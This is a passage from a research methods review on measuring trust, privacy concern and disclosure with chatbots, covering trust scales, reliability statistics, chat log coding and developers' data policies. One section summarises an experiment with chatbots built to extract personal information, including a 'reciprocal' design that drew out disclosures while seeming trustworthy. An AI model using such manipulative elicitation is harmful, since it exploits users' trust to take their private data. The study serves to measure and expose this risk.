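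Perceived security has had much less attention. Leschanowsky and colleagues would establish a product's security by measurement and certification first, and ask users about it only in a few cases, such as when testing a login method. This is sensible for judging the product, but anyone studying whether users overestimate its security still has to ask them how secure they think it is.

### Scales for trust

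Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) designed the best-known scale for trust in machines for automated systems, long before people could converse with them. Several later scales use the three grounds for trust from Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), a study of 403 US adults, uses one of these later scales, which has eleven items and was developed by Choung, David and Ross (2023).

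Two newer scales measure trust in the current generation of AI specifically. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), developed with a survey of 1,000 people in the United States. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS), developed with two surveys of 1,546 and 1,426 people in China and the United States.

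| Scale | What it is meant to measure | Sample item | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 12 items | Trust and distrust in an automated system | The system is deceptive | The company behind the system |
| Choung and colleagues, 11 items | Competence, and human-like qualities such as caring and honesty | "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" | Emotional attachment |
| TILLMI, 6 items | Closeness to language models and reliance on them | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" | Accuracy and the handling of data |
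| HAITS, 22 items | Affection, competence, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | "AI is my close friend" | What the company does with data |

De Duro and colleagues removed two of TILLMI's original eight items for statistical reasons. One was about feeling free to share ideas with a language model, and the other was about the model working precisely, without made-up answers. The remaining six include an item about spending a lot of time improving one's prompts, which people might do because they trust the model or because it has given them bad answers.

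Another of the remaining items is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." It makes two claims, and a careful person could agree with the second but reject the first. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the opening words. They had tested the items beforehand by having GPT-4 generate 800 sets of answers, which seemed to reflect the whole sentence. Simulating respondents is an easy way to look for some faults, but it did not prevent this one. Asking a few people to think aloud as they answered might have prevented it.

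TILLMI also makes little sense for people who have never used a language model, who made up 479 of the 1,000 respondents. Total scores can range from 6 to 30, and non-users averaged 7.4 while users averaged 14.6. Part of that difference reflects lack of use rather than lack of trust, because a non-user has to disagree with the item about improving prompts. De Duro and colleagues left non-users out when they worked out the structure of the scale.

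HAITS covers more ground, but some of its items come from questionnaires about trust between people and do not fit chatbots well. One item under "benevolence and integrity" is about being able to confide in the AI and know that it would not discuss one's concerns with others. With a friend, this is a matter of loyalty, but with a chatbot it is a belief about confidentiality, and partly a factual one. Someone who agrees may mean that the chatbot will not gossip or that the company will not pass the conversation on, an ambiguity that also arose with companion apps in the interviews above. Another item is about the AI not criticising the respondent in front of other people, which hardly applies to a chatbot used alone.

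Sun and colleagues also used the four HAITS scores to sort the people in their second survey into six profiles.

| Profile | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling trust in competence, little affection or belief in good intentions |
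| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and intentions, little affection, low perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

It is better not to add everything into one total, because the rational trusters' lack of affection would make them look less trusting than they are. The last profile, which contains only about 50 people, is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist, as when someone values a companion app's support but suspects its commercial motives. However, all the trust items are favourable to AI and all the risk items are unfavourable, so people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire would also fall into this profile.

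The number of profiles was also partly a choice. One common statistical index kept improving up to eight profiles, the most that Sun and colleagues tried, while other tests supported six. The shares describe online survey panel members who had used generative AI, not the public of either country.

### Cronbach's alpha and what it misses

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. It depends on how strongly the items correlate with each other and on how many there are. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation *r* between pairs, the formula is:

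α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose the average correlation between items is 0.2, which is weak. With three items, alpha is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. With ten items, it is 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. The longer scale passes the 0.70 threshold that many papers use, even though its items are no more closely related. Three items would need an average correlation of about 0.44 to reach 0.70.

The longer scale is more reliable, because errors in individual answers partly cancel out. But alpha cannot show that the items measure a single thing. For example, a scale might have three items about a chatbot's accuracy and three about its confidentiality, with correlations of 0.8 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. Of the 15 pairs of items, six correlate at 0.8 and nine at zero, so the average correlation is 0.32 and alpha is 0.74. A researcher who looked only at alpha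 would accept the scale and report one "trust" score for two unrelated opinions.

The 0.70 threshold for alpha has a weaker basis than its popularity suggests. Gross traces it to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, who accepted 0.70 only to "save time and energy" and wanted 0.80 for basic research. Repetitive wording can raise alpha. Liu and colleagues, for example, used one item about whether the chatbot probably cares about people's well-being and another about whether it is probably sincerely concerned about users' problems. These are nearly the same question, so consistent answers to them add little information.

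Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. Suppose privacy concern and the amount people tell a chatbot truly correlate at −0.50. If a researcher measures the amount perfectly but uses a concern scale with a reliability of 0.43, the expected correlation in the data is −0.50 × √0.43, or about −0.33. Researchers have long discussed a "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about privacy but act as if they do not. Groß points out that poor scales could explain some of it.

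Alpha can also be low for the harmless reason that the items cover different behaviours. Hannig and colleagues' three items on caution about false answers had low consistency, but each covered a separate precaution, and someone who checks facts elsewhere may see no need to reword prompts. Such items are better reported individually.

### Average variance extracted and discriminant validity

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether items measure one thing or several. They look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would explain why answers to certain items rise and fall together. Each item has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with its factor. The squared loading is the share of the variation in answers to that item that the factor explains. Average variance extracted (AVE) is the average of these squares across a factor's items.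 The usual minimum is 0.50, which means the factor explains, on average, half the variation in answers to its items.

The five HAITS items on benevolence and integrity make a good exercise:

| Item, in brief | Loading | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Would not discuss my concerns with others | 0.777 | 0.604 |
| Would want to listen | 0.728 | 0.530 |
| Would not criticise me in front of others | 0.581 | 0.338 |
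| Would not think my worries silly | 0.617 | 0.381 |
| Would not knowingly hurt my organisation | 0.679 | 0.461 |
| Average | | 0.463 |

Sun and colleagues report an AVE of 0.589 for this group, which would pass, but the loadings in their table give 0.46, which is too low. The alpha for the same five items is good, at 0.81. Anyone considering a scale can repeat this calculation in a few minutes if its designers have published the loadings.

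Discriminant validity means that two factors are distinct. A common test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, compares the correlation between two factors with the square root of each factor's AVE. That square root is close to a typical loading, so the test roughly checks whether each factor is more strongly related to its own items than to the other factor. If it isn't, the two scores probably measure much the same thing.

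Liu and colleagues' trust scale failed this test when it was divided into benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, which is higher than the square roots of their AVEs (0.814 and 0.899), so the researchers merged the two into a single score for human-like trust and kept competence separate. Without the merger, a report that users rated a chatbot's benevolence higher than its integrity would have relied on a distinction that these users hardly made.

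This doesn't prove that benevolence and integrity are the same. The participants answered after reading a short introduction to an invented chatbot and before talking to it, so they had almost nothing to base separate opinions on. People who know a company's record might well consider it honest but selfish.

Measuring human-like trust separately from trust in competence proved useful. Liu and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust a little but made no difference to trust in competence. A single overall score would have blurred this difference, and a company might have responded by advertising the chatbot's accuracy, even though the label hadn't affected trust in its competence.

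TILLMI has a similar problem to Liu and colleagues' three-part scale. Its two parts, closeness and reliance, correlate at 0.94. De Duro and colleagues kept them separate on theoretical grounds and because the parts related somewhat differently to other measures, such as cognitive flexibility. But earlier in the paper they had treated a correlation below 0.85 as the sign that two factors were worth keeping.

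A later study supports merging them. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) gave the original eight items to Italian adults once a week for four weeks. They found one factor instead of two in the answers of 701 people who had heard of language models. They removed the item about having the last word and kept the two that De Duro and colleagues had dropped, so the Italian version has seven items and shares only five with the American one. "TILLMI scores" from two reports may therefore not be comparable.

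Comparing groups requires another check, called measurement invariance, which tests whether people with the same level of trust give the same answers whichever group they belong to. HAITS passed fully for men and women but only partly for China and the United States, where people with equal trust answered some items differently. Unless researchers adjust for those items, a gap between the two countries' average scores could come from the wording or from how people in each country use an agreement scale.

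### What technology-acceptance models claim

Many researchers measure privacy, security and trust to explain why people use a product. About a third of the privacy and security papers in Leschanowsky and colleagues' review did this for conversational AI. Most started from the Technology Acceptance Model, which explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people find a technology, and by their attitude towards using it. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology adds influences such as other people's opinions and practical support, and its second version adds enjoyment, price and habit. None of these models originally included privacy or trust, so researchers have added them in different places.

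In a typical study, people fill in scales for all of these concepts in one sitting and say how likely they are to use the product. The researchers draw arrows between the concepts, for example from perceived risk to trust and from trust to intention to use. They then use structural equation modelling to estimate the strength of all the arrows together from the correlations in the answers. Researchers usually expect trust to encourage use, and privacy and security risks to discourage it.

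The results on trust and privacy risk conflict. Vimalkumar and colleagues (2021) found that people who trusted voice assistants more also intended to use them more, and that perceived privacy risk had no direct effect on intention. Pal and colleagues (2022) found no significant effect of trust for voice-controlled devices, and Dekkal and colleagues (2023) found none for insurance chatbots. Cao and colleagues (2022), who asked Airbnb guests about voice assistants, found that privacy risk did have an effect.

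Some of this conflict may come from how researchers' models connect risk, trust and use. Suppose perceived risk and trust correlate at −0.5, trust and use correlate at 0.4, and risk affects use only by lowering trust. Risk and use should then correlate at −0.5 × 0.4, or −0.2. Two researchers could use the same data and reach different conclusions: one who leaves trust out of the model will report that risk reduces use, while one who includes it will find no direct effect and may report that privacy risk has no significant effect. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that risk may affect use through trust, which would fit Vimalkumar and colleagues' results.

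Poor scales make conflicting results harder to interpret. If the items for trust and perceived risk overlap heavily, the model has little information for estimating their separate contributions, and small differences between samples can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. The studies also cover different products and countries, and "trust" does not mean the same thing in all of them. Two studies may not really disagree when a result is significant in only one of them, since their estimates can be close together on either side of the significance threshold.

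### Why one survey cannot show what causes what

Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they measure everything at one time. Researchers choose the direction of the arrows before they estimate the model, and a good fit does not show that they chose correctly. The three correlations in the example above are equally compatible with at least three explanations:

- People who see more risk trust the chatbot less, and so use it less.
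- People who use the chatbot more come to trust it, and so see less risk.
- Trust comes first, and affects both how much risk people see and how much they use the chatbot.

Each of these explanations predicts the same three correlations (−0.5, 0.4 and −0.2), so more data of this kind could not distinguish between them. But they lead to different decisions, because reducing people's sense of risk would increase use under the first explanation and not affect it under the other two.

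Simpler findings have the same problem. In Sun and colleagues' data, total trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people used generative AI. Trust may lead people to use it more, good experiences may build trust, or enthusiasm for technology may produce both. De Duro and colleagues found that people who trusted language models more reported less distress, but they say they cannot tell which affects which.

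Repeating the survey with the same people can show whether trust or use changed first. Leschanowsky and colleagues found only one privacy and security paper that followed people for as long as two months. Even with repeated surveys, something else may have changed both trust and use, so a claim about causes needs a randomised experiment if one is possible.

### A rule for choosing a scale

The choice of questionnaire should start from the decision that the answers will affect, rather than from a list of popular scales. Researchers can first state in one sentence whose opinion matters, what it is about, and which system or company it concerns. A hospital considering a chatbot might write, "We need to know how likely patients think it is that the provider will pass their messages to someone else." Researchers can then find the closest scale and read every item. If someone could hold a strong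 opinion on this question and still have no reason to agree or disagree with most of the items, the scale is unsuitable, even if its alpha is high.

| What the decision depends on | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Whether the people surveyed are unusually worried in general | IUIPC-8, as background information |
| How risky they think one system is | A few new items that specify the system, the recipient and the harm |
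| Whether they doubt a system's competence or its intentions | The 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues, reported as two scores |
| Whether they feel attached to it | The affection items from HAITS |
| Whether their beliefs about it are correct | Separate true-or-false statements, not a scale |

Researchers should use a complete scale or a complete part of one, changing only the name of the system unless an item makes no sense. They should ask five to ten people from the intended group to think aloud as they answer, then try the questionnaire on a few hundred more. Sun and colleagues planned for ten respondents per item in the second HAITS survey, but that rule would give only 110 people for an eleven-item scale, and Groß's smallest sample was 205. Researchers should then calculate alpha and AVE for each part, and merge parts that people do not distinguish. After that, they should keep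 the wording fixed, because new wording could itself change the scores.

A trust score alone cannot show whether people trust a system too much. An average of 5.5 out of 7 may be far too high for one chatbot and too low for another, and inspecting a provider's storage rules will not produce a figure on the same seven-point scale. A study of calibration therefore also needs the checkable statements. The study should report results for each statement separately, without calculating Cronbach's alpha, because someone who knows that a court can demand their chats may not know how long the company keeps them.

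## Measuring what users disclose

A questionnaire records what people think about a chatbot, but not what they type into it. The privacy paradox, the mismatch between people's stated privacy worries and their behavior, suggests that the two can differ widely. To find out how much users put at risk, researchers therefore have to measure self-disclosure, or what users tell a system about themselves, directly or in passing.

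An early study, *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001), analysed how 171 people, mostly students in Berlin, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket with the help of an animated sales assistant, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The participants first answered questions about their attitude to privacy. The assistant then offered them 56 questions, some of which had little to do with the purchase, such as how photogenic they considered themselves. Every question had a "no answer" button, yet most participants answered most of the questions, whatever privacy concerns they had reported.

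Before shopping, participants also signed one of two privacy statements. One listed their rights under European law, while the other warned that an anonymous organisation would receive their data for unknown uses. The wording made no difference to how much they disclosed. However, most people risk little by describing themselves as photogenic, and the researchers had told everyone that the product search would not work properly without truthful answers.

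### Rival explanations of the privacy paradox

One explanation is that people make a reasoned trade, giving up some privacy when the benefit seems worth the risk. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, rejects some commentators' further conclusion that people value privacy very little and the law should therefore protect it less. In one experiment he describes, nearly all the shoppers bought a DVD from a shop that charged one euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, although most had said they had a very strong interest in data protection. They had judged the risk of telling one shop two facts, and Solove argues that this reveals little about how much they value privacy in general.

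Another explanation is ignorance. Someone who thinks that health privacy law covers chatbots, as some interviewees above did, may disclose more than they otherwise would. But knowledge doesn't always change what people do. Solove cites a 2019 study of phone apps in which the participants had technical backgrounds and understood the risks better than most people, but still would not pay for privacy.

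People may also disclose information because they have given up trying to control it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that routine corporate practices encourage this feeling. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds* reports a survey in which more than half of Americans did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. Solove considers resignation rational, because nobody can find out how thousands of organisations will combine their data over the years.

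The last explanation is that researchers have compared unlike things. They compare an attitude, measured by asking about privacy in general, with a single act involving one recipient, such as answering a sales assistant. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum argue that people closely adapt their behaviour to the context, which a general question leaves out. Unreliable scales, which Groß blamed for part of the paradox, would make the gap look even wider.

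These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person on different days. But they predict different results, so researchers can test them.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reasoned trade | People disclose more as the benefit grows, and can say what they are risking |
| Ignorance | People disclose less once they learn the facts |
| Resignation | People know the facts and dislike them, but think withholding is pointless |
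| Mismatched measures | The gap shrinks when the question and the act concern the same data, recipient and purpose |

### Asking people what they would disclose

The cheapest method is to describe a situation and ask people what they would share. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen et al., 2026) did this with 1,388 Dutch adults from a representative panel. Each participant imagined having two health conditions, one less sensitive (such as anaemia) and one more sensitive (such as an eating disorder), and using a chatbot to ask about each condition or summarise a letter about it. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to share personal information, such as their medical data.

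Average willingness to disclose was 2.61, a little below the midpoint of the scale. The sensitivity of the condition had no detectable effect on it and barely affected willingness to use the chatbot (2.83 for less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for more sensitive ones). Perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks. When Beets and colleagues considered both together, a person one standard deviation above average in perceived benefits was 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose. A person equally far above average in perceived risks was 0.18 standard deviations less willing.

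This fits the idea of a reasoned trade, but the risk score averaged ten worries about chatbots, only one of which was a leak of private information. A score for privacy risk alone might have predicted disclosure better. Participants also rated benefits, risks and willingness in the same sitting, so people who like chatbots may have given favourable answers throughout.

Scenario surveys can include people who have never used a chatbot, who made up well over a third of this sample. They also let researchers vary one detail at a time without collecting anyone's secrets. Their main weakness is that participants have nothing at stake. Someone without an eating disorder can easily say they would mention one, and Beets and colleagues acknowledge that people may weigh benefits and risks differently in real life.

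### Coding chat logs

Logs of real conversations avoid that weakness. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 21.3 per cent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained explicit personal health information. Users most often mentioned their age, gender or occupation as context for a question about health or fitness. Direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, appeared in only 632 conversations, or about one in 280.

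How much users disclose also varies with the role they give the chatbot. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), users revealed personal information in more than 35 per cent of their turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 per cent when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. Health information appeared in 11.7 per cent of all turns.

That figure is consistent with the 21.3 per cent above, because one is a share of turns and the other is a share of whole conversations. Suppose each message has a 5 per cent chance of containing a health fact, independently of the others. A conversation with ten messages then has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one. A third study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), reports that 34.5 per cent of single messages contain some personal information. Anyone who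 quotes such a figure should state the unit.

Logs can also correct what people report about themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9 per cent of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The two figures measure different things, since a person can have one such conversation and still use the app mainly for fun. As with polls, the most private users are probably the least likely to take part.

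A log does not show what users decided to leave out, what they deleted before sending, or whether the information they gave was true.

### Coding one message line by line

To turn a log into data, researchers need written rules for what counts as disclosure. A single yes-or-no code for "personal information" would hide an important pattern. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* cites evidence that users of conversational AI share sensitive facts about their health and lifestyle while withholding details that identify them directly. Three codes can capture this:

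- A direct identifier is a detail that can point to one person almost by itself, such as a full name, phone number or email address.
- A sensitive fact belongs to a list of topics that the researchers fix in advance, such as health, sex, religion, money and crime.
- A fact given in passing is anything personal, other than an identifier, that the message reveals without asking about it.

A fact can be both sensitive and mentioned in passing, so coders mark each code yes or no separately. They also record whom the information is about. Here is an invented message, coded line by line.

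| Line | Identifier | Sensitive | In passing | About |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi, I'm Nadia Brandt. | Yes | No | No | User |
| I started sertraline three weeks ago and I still can't sleep. | No | Yes | No | User |
| Can I take anything before my night shift at the Ashcombe care home? | No | No | Yes | User |
| My husband says melatonin helped when he was off work with depression. | No | Yes | Yes | Husband |
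| Keep it short please, I'm on my phone. | No | No | No | Nobody |

The second line mentions sertraline, an antidepressant that doctors prescribe for several conditions, so a coder who writes "has depression" is guessing. It is safer to code only what the message states and to record inferences in a separate column. The third line seems harmless by itself, but the name of the workplace would make it much easier to find the right Nadia Brandt, so coders should keep a total for the whole conversation as well as for each line.

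Two people should code a sample independently to test the rules. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose each of two coders marks 10 of 100 messages as sensitive, but they choose the same message only six times. They also agree on 86 messages that are not sensitive, so they agree on 92 per cent of the total. Even if they had marked messages at random, they would have agreed on about 82 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

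κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, a kappa of 0.56 gives the coders reason to discuss the messages they disagreed on, rewrite the rules and code a fresh sample. Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each code, because in a combined score, near-perfect agreement on names could hide poor agreement on facts mentioned in passing. If software codes the full log, researchers should compare its coding with a human coder's in the same way.

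### Watching people while they chat

Observing users can show why they disclose information, which chat logs cannot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) recorded the screens of ten computer science students who thought aloud while using a copy of the ChatGPT interface. The students summarised emails, sorted customer complaints and searched long contracts. The researchers had placed names, addresses and social security numbers in this material, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy until it was over.

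In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. Another left out a few details early on but later stopped doing so. The tenth hardly used the chatbot, and none of the ten opened the privacy settings.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain details, and offered to remove or disguise them. Of the nine students who saw it, three disguised everything it flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. By design, the panel did not flag other kinds of sensitive information, such as bank account numbers. Only one student looked for these. Four others noticed that the panel had missed or might have missed some details but did nothing about it.

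Once the panel raised the subject, the students gave reasons for what they did. Eight considered whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. Some considered the effort involved, and one said that anyone who disguised names would have to put the real ones back into the answer by hand. They disagreed about whose information deserved more care. One student was more protective of her own details than of other people's, while another did not mind sharing his own.

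The first session suggests that most of the students weighed the benefits of disclosure against the risks only after something interrupted them, even though these reasons resemble a deliberate choice. None of the rival explanations of the privacy paradox fully explains this, because inattention is different from ignorance. A person can know that a contract contains a social security number and not think about it while searching for the rules on parking.

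The study cannot show how much of the change the panel caused. Every student used the chatbot without the panel first, so practice may explain some of it. The details were also invented. The researchers encouraged students to treat them as real, but people may take less care with invented details than with their own.

### Chatbots built to draw out personal information

A randomised experiment can show what causes people to disclose more. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that tried to collect personal information and randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of them or to an ordinary chatbot. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and all had used chatbots before. They could talk about anything, and they knew only that the researchers wanted to learn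 about their experience.

The experiment compared four approaches, with about 125 people in each group:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information.
- The benefit chatbot was meant to give a useful answer first and then ask.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but offered sympathy and reassurance as it asked.

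Each approach ran on three language models, which made twelve chatbots. Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures with a program that searched every conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from hobbies to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand. The program's results matched the hand coding closely, with a kappa of 0.82, whereas an older, widely used tool reached only 0.32.

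| Chatbot | Personal information collected | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none in most conversations | Low risk |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit | Asked too much, higher risk, less trusted |
| Benefit | Most, level with direct | Asked too much, higher risk, less trusted than ordinary |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct and benefit, far more than ordinary | Lower risk than direct and benefit, trusted about as much as ordinary |

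More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to one of the three chatbots that sought personal information revealed some. In a separate comparison, Zhan and colleagues offered people a more personalised experience if they filled in a form before the chat, and only 24 per cent gave any information. The largest model collected more than the two smaller ones. People felt that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or trust it less.

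Many participants noticed the direct and benefit chatbots' questions. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the benefit chatbot, and one wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found it artificial when it told stories about other people's similar experiences. Participants considered its questions roughly as relevant and justified as those of the ordinary chatbot, which rarely asked for personal information.

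Some people who noticed the prying protected themselves by lying. The researchers compared what participants had said in the chat with their Prolific records, which include age and country. Of the 41 people who said they had given false information and had mentioned details that could be checked against these records, 40 had in fact lied. Thirty-three of those 40 had talked to the direct or benefit chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. The low figure for the ordinary chatbot means little, because people had few occasions to lie to it. But the reciprocal chatbot asked for personal information about as often as the direct and benefit ones, so a lack of occasions is unlikely to explain its low figure.

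False answers inflate the totals, because the program counted a made-up age as a disclosure. Suppose the direct chatbot collects ten details from someone, four of them false, and the reciprocal chatbot collects seven true ones. The direct chatbot would score higher even though it collected only six true details. The count would also make the person who lied look careless about privacy, which would exaggerate the privacy paradox. Researchers should therefore ask people afterwards whether they told the truth, and check a sample of answers against records where they can.

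Some groups disclosed much more than others because of the chatbot's design. Differences in general privacy concern cannot explain the gap, since the groups had similar scores on the general privacy scale IUIPC-8. This supports the view that general attitudes are a poor guide to specific acts, although comparing groups does not show whether the more worried people within each group disclosed less. The experiment covered only one conversation per person, and some participants may have been more open because they trusted a university.

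### Collecting real secrets ethically

Participants cannot fully consent to an experiment without knowing its purpose, but an experiment on disclosure works badly if they know it. Zhan and colleagues obtained consent to a partial description, explained everything at the end and let people withdraw their data without penalty. An ethics board approved the plan. Researchers who do this should report how many people withdraw, because those who revealed the most have the strongest reason to withdraw.

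Researchers also have to protect what they collect. Zhan and colleagues ran the chatbots and the coding program on their university's own computers, so no outside company received the conversations. Participants had agreed that the conversations might be published without names, but the team decided against it. A career history with a few dates can be enough to find someone on LinkedIn, even without their name. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published examples from the donated Character.AI chats only in paraphrase.

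A user's consent does not cover the other people they mention. Nadia Brandt could agree to donate her message, but her husband never agreed to tell researchers about his depression. A sensible rule is to code the messages quickly, keep the codes and delete the text as soon as the checks are complete. Researchers also need a plan for responding if someone discloses abuse or an intention to harm themselves. They should not collect real details if invented ones can answer their question, as they largely could in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study.

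### Whether language models can stand in for participants

Simulated participants would avoid most of these problems, since they have no private information to reveal. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 real people from five published studies. It gave each model facts about a person, such as how often they used chatbots and what they had said about privacy in general, and asked it to answer questions about sharing data as that person would.

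The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time when given a person's experience and attitudes, only about four points more than the 36.3 per cent it scored with no information about the person. Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone. Models were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience, who are often the people a company most wants to understand.

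Only exact matches counted as correct. If a person had answered "usually" on a five-point scale, a model's answer of "often" was scored as wrong, just like "never". A model could therefore be useful for estimating a group's average even if it missed many individual answers. Newer models might also do better, although larger versions and more reasoning time made almost no difference among those tested.

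A more basic limitation is that the "behaviour" in PrivacySim consists of survey answers, such as how often people say they share their name, email address or phone number with a chatbot. Models predict individuals' answers poorly, and the results do not show how well they would predict what people actually type. Simulated participants should therefore not replace real ones.

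## Establishing the actual privacy risk

The harm a disclosure can do depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Most of this happens inside companies that outsiders cannot inspect, so researchers piece together the facts from the companies' policies, the data a browser sends during a chat, tests of what someone could infer from stored chats, and past exposures.

### What the companies have put in writing

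In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared what six US developers say about their chatbots. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened accounts to collect the documents a new user would see. They collected 28 documents in total, six of them from OpenAI.

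The team coded the documents by hand, using categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law and adding new ones for AI training. They avoided language models because of the risk of errors. A second member reviewed each person's coding, which is a weaker check than having two people code the same document independently.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default.

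| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified in its policies | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on AI training is least direct for Amazon, whose policies did not mention it. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the chat window that Amazon might review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Google's entry is also uncertain, because the paper's text describes Google as offering no clear way to opt out. A "no" in the last column covers only ordinary chats, since all six companies seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations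 or quality checks.

Policies also change quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had agreed to it. That August, it announced that it would train on users' chats unless they opted out, and King and colleagues updated their results just before publication. Anthropic now keeps chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out of training. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported in September that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still state that they store chats and train on them, and that users can change some of this in the settings. For Nova, Meta AI and Copilot, an evaluator should treat the 2025 findings as a starting point and check the current documents. The type of account also matters, because companies usually exclude business customers' chats from training.

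A privacy policy is good evidence when a company admits to something unpopular, because it has little reason to invent that. Reassuring statements are harder to rely on. Microsoft, for example, states that it removes names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks such a promise, but users cannot check whether the company has kept it. Many statements also describe only what a company is permitted to do. If a company "may" use chats for training, nobody outside it can tell whether it used a particular chat.

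Users may miss a company's privacy disclosures even when they are accurate and public. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI's documents mentioned that people review some chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have since sued the company, alleging that outside reviewers read millions of conversations and that OpenAI misled them about privacy. The lawsuit does not establish that number, but it suggests that some users had not expected people to read their chats.

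### What a browser sends during a chat

Some data flows are visible from the user's own computer. A web page usually contains code from other companies, for example to show advertisements, count visitors or offer customer support, and the browser sends data to those companies as the page runs. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic on the websites of 20 popular chatbots. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and waited for the answer. They chose this prompt because it concerns health and implies a location.

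The researchers then searched the recordings for the prompt, words from it, the chat's title and address, and the account's name and email address. Websites often encode or compress what they send, so the researchers decoded the traffic first and also searched for disguised versions of each item. One common disguise is a hash, a string of characters that a formula produces from an email address. The string looks meaningless, but the same address always produces the same string, so a company that receives it from two websites can tell that both have the same visitor. Perplexity and SeaArt both sent hashed email addresses to outside companies.

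| What the chatbot's website did | Chatbots, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent data to at least one outside company | 17 |
| Sent the address or identifier of the chat | 15 |
| Sent readable text from the conversation | 3 |

The three in the last row, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, all used Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can replay a visit. Clarity received the exact prompt, parts of the answer, and the user's name and email address. This was the most revealing data flow in the study, but all three companies left Clarity out of their privacy policies, which did name some other outside recipients.

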